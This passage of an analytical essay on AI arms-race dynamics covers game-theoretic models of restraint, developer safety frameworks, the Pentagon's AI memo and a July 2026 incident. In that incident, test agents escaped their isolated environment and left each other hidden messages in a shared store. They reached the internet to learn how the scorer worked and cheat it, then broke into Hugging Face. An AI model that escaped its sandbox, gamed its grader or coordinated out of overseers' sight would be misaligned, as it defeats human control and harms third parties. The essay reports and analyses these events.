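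The model also uses a weaker form of restraint than most proposals for a pause. If both countries choose the normal pace, somebody still builds AGI, and the model assigns no catastrophic cost to that outcome. It therefore shows when countries might agree to be careful, but doesn't cover agreements to stop development.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again and again, with some chance in each round that AGI does not arrive. The countries earn something from their AI in the meantime. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C what each country earns in a round when both are careful, and F what a country earns if it accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual care is stable when

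((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

In the example where c is 2, accelerating was worth 0.4 more than being careful. If p is 0.9, being careful becomes stable once it earns about 0.04 more per round than accelerating. If p is 0.5, it has to earn over 0.4 more. Countries that think AGI is far away therefore find it easier to cooperate, provided being careful earns more in the meantime.

That condition seems doubtful for frontier AI, because a faster developer usually has better products to sell. If F is larger than C, the interim earnings make restraint harder. Even with c at 3, where restraint was stable in the simple game, a country that could earn 0.1 more per round by accelerating alone would have reason to do so when p is 0.9. A country might therefore join the race for the interim earnings even if the final prize alone would not be reason enough.

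Countries can counter this temptation by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. When AGI is probably many rounds away, this threat works if both do better when both are careful than when both accelerate. They must also be able to detect cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

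### When would a moratorium suit both sides?

Roussel and colleagues ask when a government would pause the development of superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, a country that pauses takes every precaution, and one that races accepts a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI if it wins. In the harshest version, winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat.

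A pause in this model only slows the competition down. If two equally capable countries both pause, each still has a 50 percent chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's speed gives it about an 82 percent chance of winning. Racing is then worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This falls below 0.5 once C is more than about 1.6. From there until C reaches about 8.9, each country will pause if the other does but still wants to race if the other races. Above 8.9, pausing is best whatever the rival does. Pausing can be best even against a rival that races because the country that pauses still wins sometimes, and its AI is safe when it does.

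The payoffs in the earlier table give a C of 4.5, in the middle of the trust region. Roussel and colleagues' formulas also show how the thresholds change when two equally capable countries face other conditions.

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
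| Loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, little uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Uncertainty helps because it makes cutting corners less effective. When uncertainty doubles, a racer's chance of beating a rival that pauses falls from 82 to 68 percent.

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause than the laggard. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both behave alike. By the same formulas, the leader will pause whatever its rival does once C is above 1.4, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. Above 3.6, both pause without needing to trust each other, while equal rivals do so only once C reaches 8.9. This gives some support to staying ahead of a rival rather than matching it, but only if the leader does pause.

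The evidence for the 15 percent figure is weaker than it looks. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters such as permanent loss of control. Those surveys asked about AI in general, but the model requires an estimate of how much danger racing adds compared with careful development, which it assumes has no risk.

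They also argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence includes public letters, opinion polls, the AI safety institutes that several governments began setting up in 2023, and President Biden's order that companies share safety test results, which President Trump later rescinded. Public concern may well be rising, but a new government can be less concerned than the last.

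### Why a bigger disaster might not stop anyone

In these models, restraint is possible if the potential catastrophe is severe enough. However, Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe may not affect the decision to deploy.

Let V be the value of a safe AGI to the country that deploys it first, π the chance that it is safe, D the harm that a catastrophe does to each country, and I the cost of deployment. If the loser gets no share of the prize, deploying first is worth

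πV − (1 − π)D − I

The country that comes second bears the same catastrophe without having a chance at the prize, so coming second is worth

−(1 − π)D

A country deploys when going first is better than coming second. The term (1 − π)D is on both sides of that comparison and cancels out, leaving πV > I, or V > I/π. The size of the disaster, D, therefore doesn't affect the decision.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10, V is 50 and D is 500. Deploying is worth 40 − 100 − 10, or −70, and waiting for the rival to deploy is worth −100. Both are losses, but deploying is better by 30. If D rises to 5,000, deploying is worth −970 and waiting is worth −1,000, a difference that is still 30.

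With D at 500, a country can expect to gain from deploying only if V is above 137.5, but a country afraid of coming second will deploy once V is above 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows with D, because a bigger disaster raises the upper limit but not the lower one.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. Let π now be the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, and D the harm from retaliation if it does not. A country that waits suffers nothing, because the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. It therefore strikes first only if

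V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π

A more destructive retaliation raises this threshold, which is how mutual assured destruction is supposed to work. With the same numbers as before, the threshold is again 137.5, and it rises to 1,262.5 when D is 5,000.

The two formulas differ only in what happens when a country waits. Its rival also holds back in the nuclear case, but in the AGI case the rival deploys an AI that is exactly as likely to cause a catastrophe as the country's own. Tan's result therefore depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the danger. The model lets safety improve with research time, but it compares going first with coming second at the same moment, so it leaves out any safety gained if a country's waiting delays deployment.

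The result changes, and the size of the disaster matters a great deal, if waiting sometimes prevents deployment altogether. In the example with D at 500, suppose the rival deploys with probability u when this country waits, and that nothing bad happens if the rival doesn't deploy. Waiting is then worth −100u, which is better than −70 when u is below 0.7. With D at 5,000, waiting is better when u is below 0.97, so a 5 percent chance that the rival will also hold back is enough to justify it.

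Tan attributes the RAND model's different conclusion to timing. The RAND model, by Abraham and colleagues, covers countries that are deciding whether to race, while Tan's covers countries that are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. The distinction is fair, and the two models agree about what to do against a rival that is certain to go ahead. But certainty is a strong assumption about a decision as momentous as deploying AGI, and it fits the last weeks of a close race better than the years before it.

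The model is more disturbing when each country thinks its own AI is the safer one, though at most one of them can be right. Suppose a country believes that its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. With D at 500, deploying first seems to reduce its expected harm by 50, on top of any prize. It would then deploy an AGI worth nothing to it just to keep the rival from deploying a less safe one. The more it fears a catastrophe, the stronger this reason becomes.

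Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of D. That conclusion has the same weakness. A disaster that frightened both governments could make each expect more caution from the other. It could also lead them to adopt Tan's proposals to penalize whoever deploys an unsafe AGI and to share the prize with the loser. With D at 500, the loser would need about 48 percent of the prize to stop competition from rushing the decision.

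### The Manhattan Trap

The models above combine every danger into one number, while Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine where the dangers come from. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Countries would have little reason to race without these assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make racing disastrous, because a racing country would have to avoid an attack, keep control of its AI and then remain free at home.

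A rival that believes powerful AI will give its builder the advantage will see the project as a threat to its existence, which makes an attack more likely. A nuclear power that expects to lose its ability to retaliate may prefer a limited strike now to being permanently helpless later. Good security stops the rival from erasing the lead by stealing the technology, but that gives it more reason to attack.

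Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which a country might avoid this danger and find a problem with each. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it is not racing and there is no need to beat it. The country might hide its project, but data centres, energy use and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or the rival might hold off because it thinks it can still win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

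This argument is strong against anyone who expects both a decisive advantage and a comfortable lead, but it does not show that an attack would happen. Historical evidence suggests that governments often decide against preventive attacks, and they would have good reason to do so if the target had nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race. But they point out that an AI race would add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip factories, and that a crisis there could more easily turn into war.

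If the racers are right that AI could give one side a decisive advantage, loss of control becomes both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. And to give a decisive advantage, it would have to improve so quickly that no rival could catch up. Methods of control that worked on last month's system might then fail on this month's, with no time to develop new ones. The pressure to cut back on safety work adds further risk.

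A country could in principle gain a decisive advantage slowly, by pulling a little further ahead each year. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely because rivals would see it coming and copy the technology or intervene. They seem right about intervention but less clearly right about copying, since the feedbacks in Sytsma's economic model could let a leader pull away without any sudden jump.

### Winning abroad and losing at home

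American advocates usually defend racing as a way to protect democracy from a Chinese superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman answer that an American superintelligence could also end democracy. If it can overpower every foreign army, the few people who control it can also overpower their fellow citizens, whether they are the heads of a company, the leaders of a state project or part of the security establishment. They might be able to stage a coup without the thousands of cooperative soldiers it once required.

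Aschenbrenner himself warns that robot soldiers and police could make a dictatorship permanent, which supports this. An American president with the same robots would not need the consent of human soldiers either. Rendall and colleagues similarly write that an American monopoly could empower "internal dictators".

One safeguard would be an AI that refused unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to. Katzke and Futerman think it would need principles that override its operators' instructions. Choosing those principles is a political task as well as a technical one, and a race leaves little time for it. Such an AI would also be harder to build, because engineers would have to make it disobey its operators in some cases without making it generally disobedient. Racing encourages secrecy, so voters and legislators might learn about the arrangements only after they were in place.

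This danger depends on how power is distributed before anyone gains the advantage. Several American companies now compete at the frontier, and courts and elections still constrain the government. A secret state laboratory would remove more of these checks than rival companies would. But if one company or agency gained the decisive lead that competitors are racing for, the others could no longer restrain it. American leaders may still be less likely than Chinese leaders to abuse such power, which would be a reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, but not a reason to prefer a race to mutual restraint.

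### How much trust is enough?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust problem. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, mutual racing is worth 1, racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. Imperfect verification can therefore be enough if it gives each side that much confidence, and the confidence needed falls as racing becomes more dangerous.

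The 11 percent comes from payoffs chosen to illustrate the idea. In the earlier example the figure was 35 percent, or 77 percent when losing was much worse. Katzke and Futerman also show how a country could race despite knowing the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. An agreement that cut the 20 percent to 5 percent would reverse the decision, even though China might still cheat.

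They are optimistic that governments could check compliance with such an agreement, because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI. That expectation is harder to believe in 2026, when companies automate their own research as part of their normal business.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, takes a similar position but relies on a longer list of dangers. The list includes loss of control, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that together bring down society, and a gradual, irreversible handover of decisions to AI. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one does not rule out the others. If five independent dangers each had a 3 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 14 percent. That would be enough to turn the first row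 of the earlier table into a trust problem.

However, only the danger that racing adds should count against racing. People might gradually hand power to AI even if every country developed it slowly. The two philosophers also accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that a country's own behaviour affects whether its rival races. A country that starts a crash programme as a precaution can therefore cause its rival to race.

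### The best reply from those who favour racing

Supporters of racing can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that restraint is possible. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one of them, Hunter Ash, who rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence: "There's no mutually assured destruction. They win and you lose." A country that discovers too late that its rival cheated cannot retaliate. Ash also thinks a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. If he is right, holding back is a gamble on the rival's good faith, and in a trust problem a country that expects its rival to race should race too.

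This is a serious argument, but it justifies racing only as a response to China, so it depends on evidence that China is racing or would race secretly. The public evidence for that is thin. The argument also gives Washington a reason to improve its ability to detect cheating before giving up on an agreement.

Aschenbrenner's plan goes further because it offers a benefit even if the rival races. The United States would spend part of its lead on safety and then enforce safety rules worldwide. Rendall and colleagues object that a great deal would have to go well. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. It would also have to want the rules, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

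A better reply is that mutual restraint may be worth less than the zero assigned to it in the earlier example. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument fairly before rejecting it. Researchers may need very capable systems to study and to help with the research in order to learn how to align them. If so, a pause would delay safety research along with the danger. It would also postpone cures for diseases and other benefits, and it could prolong the uncertain period before AGI, which some contributors to Kreps and colleagues' volume fear more than the race itself. If these drawbacks make mutual restraint worth −8 instead of 0, racing alone, at −6.5, is again the better option, even with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

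The argument works best against a long pause in which nobody learns anything. It is much weaker against slower development, which would give researchers longer to study each generation of AI before the next arrives. To justify racing, its supporters would have to show that faster progress helps safety research more than the lost time hurts it. This seems unlikely, because current models already give researchers plenty to study.

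Leaders may also have different stakes from the countries they govern. One commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that superintelligence could let an individual leader live far beyond a normal lifespan. If that made winning worth 50 to a leader instead of 10, racing alone would look worthwhile up to a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. Two countries could then race even though both would be better off holding back, because their leaders stood to gain more from winning than the countries did.

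## Has competition made AI developers less careful?

Models of racing predict that developers will take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. Several developers have said in writing that a rival's conduct may change how careful they are. It is harder to establish whether competition has already made any developer careless, because outsiders mostly have to infer this from accidents, schedules and resignations.

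### What the safety frameworks permit

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions they would then take. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

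One clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards in that area. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are.

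OpenAI reasons that a rival's careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is true of some dangers. For example, if anyone can download a model that helps design a pathogen, restrictions on OpenAI's model will stop few attackers. The reasoning is much less true of loss of control, because a rival's runaway system would not make OpenAI's any safer, yet the clause also covers AI that improves itself.

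The test of "meaningful" risk has a weakness too, because small contributions can add up. Suppose a rival's careless release creates a 2 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds 0.2 percentage points. Each could call its own contribution negligible, but five of them together would raise the risk to 3 percent.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause as soon as it appeared. The promise to stay above the rival's standard keeps OpenAI from undercutting anyone. But if every developer adopted the same rule, the least careful one would determine how far all the others could lower their standards.

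Under OpenAI's framework, safety advisers also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when deciding whether a model's ordinary safeguards are sufficient. This provision may matter more in practice than the special clause, because it lets a rival's conduct influence a routine release decision without the public announcement that the clause requires.

Google DeepMind and Meta published comparable provisions in February 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that some precautions lose much of their value unless the whole industry takes them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's provision was more indirect. It reserved its highest danger level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model might not qualify if existing tools already made the attack possible.

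All of these are permissions, which a company can hold for years without using. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a company is following its framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. Even if the watchdog was right, that would not show that OpenAI acted because of a rival.

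### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next danger level. The promise had an exception for extreme emergencies, and in 2024 Anthropic added another for cases where a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it dropped the unilateral promise.

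Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. The July revision of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So it gave up the promise because of what it expected competitors to do.

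Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone, since RAND had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

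One executive told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

These reasons are hard to weigh from the announcement alone, but the new policy provides some evidence. Unclear tests could explain why Anthropic stopped using fixed danger levels, but not why its remaining commitments to delay depend on how close its competitors are and how they behave. The table lists those commitments, which mostly concern AI able to automate the company's research or dramatically speed up AI progress.

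| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with a delay if necessary |
| One competitor adopts a better precaution at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
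| The race is close and a competitor is careless | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other three. It describes the race that is most dangerous in Armstrong's model, and it is the most likely of the four. To claim a clear lead, Anthropic would need "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. That evidence would be hard to find, because the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in early December and American rivals were presumably closer.

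In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It also now has to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside experts must review some of these reports. This makes the company easier to criticise, but criticism after the fact restrains a company less than a promise to stop.

### What the Pentagon asked for

Governments, like competitors, can push AI developers to move faster. On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent senior officials a memorandum on AI strategy, published by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future in which "speed wins", and uses the phrase "AI arms race" in a passage about making components easy to replace. The memorandum names no rival country.

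According to its most quoted line, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not define alignment. He may mean AI that fails to do what its users intend, or merely military offices that have not coordinated their plans. The practical instructions are clearer:

- The armed forces should be able to use the newest models within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a primary criterion for buying them.
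- Officials should treat testing and certification rules that slow things down as "blockers", and weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services should allow "any lawful use".

In a speech that Air University reports, Hegseth said that barriers such as test and evaluation now counted as "operational risks".

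An article in Inkstick objects that this strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts AI, not by how reliable the AI is. The criticism is mostly fair, although Hegseth also asks for measures of each system's "mission impact". Thirty days is little time to find out how a new model behaves in a command system, and an office that reports its speed every month has a reason to stop testing early.

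The memorandum is the plainest statement by a government that racing justifies accepting more risk. However, it covers how the military uses AI and contains no instruction for companies to test their models less. It affects developers through the contracts.

Anthropic soon felt that effect. The company supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February Hegseth demanded that it accept any lawful use, and Amodei refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic went to court in March.

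This dispute was over how a customer may use a model, not how carefully a company builds one. It still shows how race reasoning can put pressure on a supplier's limits. A government that believes it is in a race will treat those limits as obstacles, and it can turn to a competitor if one supplier refuses to lift them. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out both uses, so the outcome was not a simple race to the bottom.

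Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week that the dispute came to a head, but it did not cite the Pentagon among its reasons for the new policy. That week it also gave up government business to keep two other limits.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best documented case so far of a leading developer losing control of its models, so it is an obvious one to examine for the effects of haste.

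OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well the company's models could hack. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many had tasks that may have had no solution, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 in the test. Instead of giving up, agents found a way to share what they learned by leaving one another messages in a shared software store. They also reached the internet and looked for ways to cheat.

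OpenAI let three researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test would be scored, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, while others refused.

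OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The sequence in OpenAI's technical report runs as follows:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was not required.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the software store, responders found that agents had taken control of it.
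- On 7 July, after two days of repairs, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The agents had a new message board the next day.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in a day later.

OpenAI already used AI to monitor the written reasoning of many models in training, and it might have prevented the break-in if it had also done so in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

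### Was haste to blame?

OpenAI blames models that had learned to cheat, persist at impossible tasks, communicate without permission and adopt one another's goals. It also blames gaps in its safeguards and its slow response to early warnings. It does not list competition or haste as a cause, but this is weak evidence that neither played a part, because a company has legal and commercial reasons not to say that it was in a hurry. The independent investigation can't settle the question either, because OpenAI's own decisions were outside its scope.

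Some facts are consistent with haste. Staff let a test continue after an alarm, and the company resumed testing two days after it discovered a serious compromise. Monitoring also takes computing power that a company short of chips might prefer to use for research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the amount at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

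Other facts fit less well with competition as the cause. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch date depended on it. The test was a safety measure, intended to show how dangerous the models were. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. People who misunderstand a danger may restart a test quickly even when they have no rival to worry about.

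The quick restart fits haste only slightly better than it fits overconfidence. Suppose a lab in a hurry would resume within two days 80 percent of the time, and a lab that was merely overconfident would do so 60 percent of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance of haste at 57 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how weak the evidence is.

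When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, which the original test had left out, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The protections were strongest where customers would have noticed a failure. It made sense to switch some of them off for the original test, because restraining a model would hide what it can do. But monitoring doesn't restrain a model, so it could have stayed on. This suggests that commercial pressure produces safety for customers more readily than safety inside the laboratory, which supports the worry that the market rewards the wrong precautions.

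There is less evidence of haste at OpenAI before the incident. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A column in Built In accuses it of rushing out GPT-5.2 after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on major benchmarks and Sam Altman declared a "code red". According to the column, Altman told employees in a memo to drop everything and fix ChatGPT. The memo is good evidence that a rival's success changed the company's priorities, but not that the company skipped tests.

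### Races in simulation

Simulated races let observers see why players take risks. The best-known series is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies and decide what to research, what to keep secret and whom to cooperate with. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described it in 2024, drawing on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. Races between the teams repeatedly made the situation less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but found them hard to keep. Weak cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

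The games are useful for showing how a race can develop among people who know it is dangerous, but they are weak evidence of how often that would happen. The designers decided how fast AI progressed and the consequences of neglecting a precaution, the findings come from facilitators' observations instead of a controlled comparison, and the players had no real company or country at stake. The games also predate most of the events described here.

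### When developers have held back

OpenAI's response to the incident is the strongest evidence against the view that competition always overrides caution. In August 2026 the company said it had paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It moved staff to security and alignment, and made monitoring compulsory whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. Staff should now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted that OpenAI did this while its rivals and its plans to sell shares to the public put it under pressure to speed up.

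How much the company gave up is uncertain. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is about a thousandth of the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. The two-week delay to research probably cost more, but it was short even compared with the three-month gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed ones. The pause also followed a public embarrassment, so it is better evidence of what a company will do after an accident than of what it will do to avoid one.

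OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it was then developing, is more impressive because it involved no accident. On 7 August the company said that Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability and that it was slowing the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to such a slowdown over these concerns. Three weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* and said that release required stronger safeguards.

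Earlier in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI has shown that a company can do so for weeks, but it is not yet clear whether one can do so for months. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause, and that several of the company's senior safety and ethics staff had recently left. They may have left because they had lost an argument about safety, but people also leave fast-growing companies for many other reasons.

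Outside scrutiny has increased too. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. But Wijk and colleagues admit that the fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing their report on the Hugging Face incident, though they stand by their conclusions.

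Competition has also spread some precautions. Within months of Anthropic's first safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require them. Anthropic claims some of the credit, which is clearly in its interest.

### How to isolate the effect of competition

An organization without rivals can also be careless. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers at its contractor had warned against flying in such cold weather. NASA was under pressure from its own launch schedule, not from a competing shuttle program. An AI company with no competitors would still want revenue sooner, and its staff would still misread alarms. Blaming competition therefore requires evidence that the company would have taken more care if its rivals had been further behind.

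The dates of safety tests would help show whether competition has made developers less careful. If it has, a developer should spend less time testing when a rival has just released a better model than when the developer is comfortably ahead. But better tools also shorten testing, since automated tests can cover more in a week than people once did in a month. The number of planned tests a company skipped would therefore be better evidence than the number of days it spent testing.

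Internal records could settle individual cases. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder lists some of the questions, which are mainly about the model, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour. An investigator interested in competition would also ask what deadline the on-call staff faced on 27 June, whether anyone proposed a longer stop on 5 July, and whether anyone mentioned a rival in the discussion.

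Sudden changes in competition offer another way to test whether rivalry makes developers hurry. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its best models for almost three weeks. If rivalry has this effect, Anthropic's competitors should have hurried a little less during that time. But the interruption was short, nobody knew how long it would last, and the government also asked OpenAI to restrict a model, so this episode can't answer the question, though a longer one might.

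The most direct evidence would come from the race clauses. OpenAI has promised to announce if it ever uses its clause to lower its safeguards because of a rival. Anthropic has promised to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, so it would be nearly as informative if Anthropic announced that it no longer had a clear lead and then quickly released such a model.

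## Can a movement make AI safer by building its own?

OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded by people who feared what others would build. They thought somebody would create powerful AI regardless, and that the result would be better if careful people took part. Governments make the same argument about hostile states, but these founders were mostly worried about careless companies.

### MIRI's change of course

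The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the first to act on this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and he initially wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He soon concluded that a superintelligence would not be benevolent by default. The institute then planned to work out the theory of a "Friendly AI" and build one before anyone less careful built something worse. A small team could hope to do that only if the main thing missing was the right ideas. Some sympathisers objected that people had justified nuclear weapons in the same way.

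MIRI never came close to building a superintelligence. Most of its published work was mathematics, for example on how a reasoning system should assign probabilities to statements it cannot yet prove. In 2017 it began a more practical programme, which it kept secret by default to avoid helping others build AI. In 2020 it announced that the programme had largely failed. By then the leading systems were huge neural networks that nobody understood well. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, and it now campaigns for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. Its leaders believe that nobody, including MIRI, could build one safely with current methods.

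MIRI may have sped up the field without building AI itself. Through MIRI's 2010 conference, DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. Sam Altman later wrote that MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December as a non-profit laboratory.

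As a counterweight to Google, OpenAI was also a competitor, and its charter of April 2018 tried to deal with this. The charter said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

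In Armstrong's model of racing, a believable promise like this would help a lot, because a leader that nobody is trying to overtake can choose complete safety. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the other project is careful enough, and competitors seldom consider each other careful enough. The clause also gives little guidance in a close race, when several projects might each expect to succeed within two years. Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model in early December 2026 and describes itself as safety-conscious, but OpenAI has not announced that it will stop competing with Anthropic.

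OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to combining in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The board asked Anthropic about a merger, but Dario Amodei declined. Although the board had the legal power to change OpenAI's direction, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days.

The need for money had already changed OpenAI. Frontier models cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. In 2025 OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation and removed the limit on profits.

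### Why Anthropic's founders left to build again

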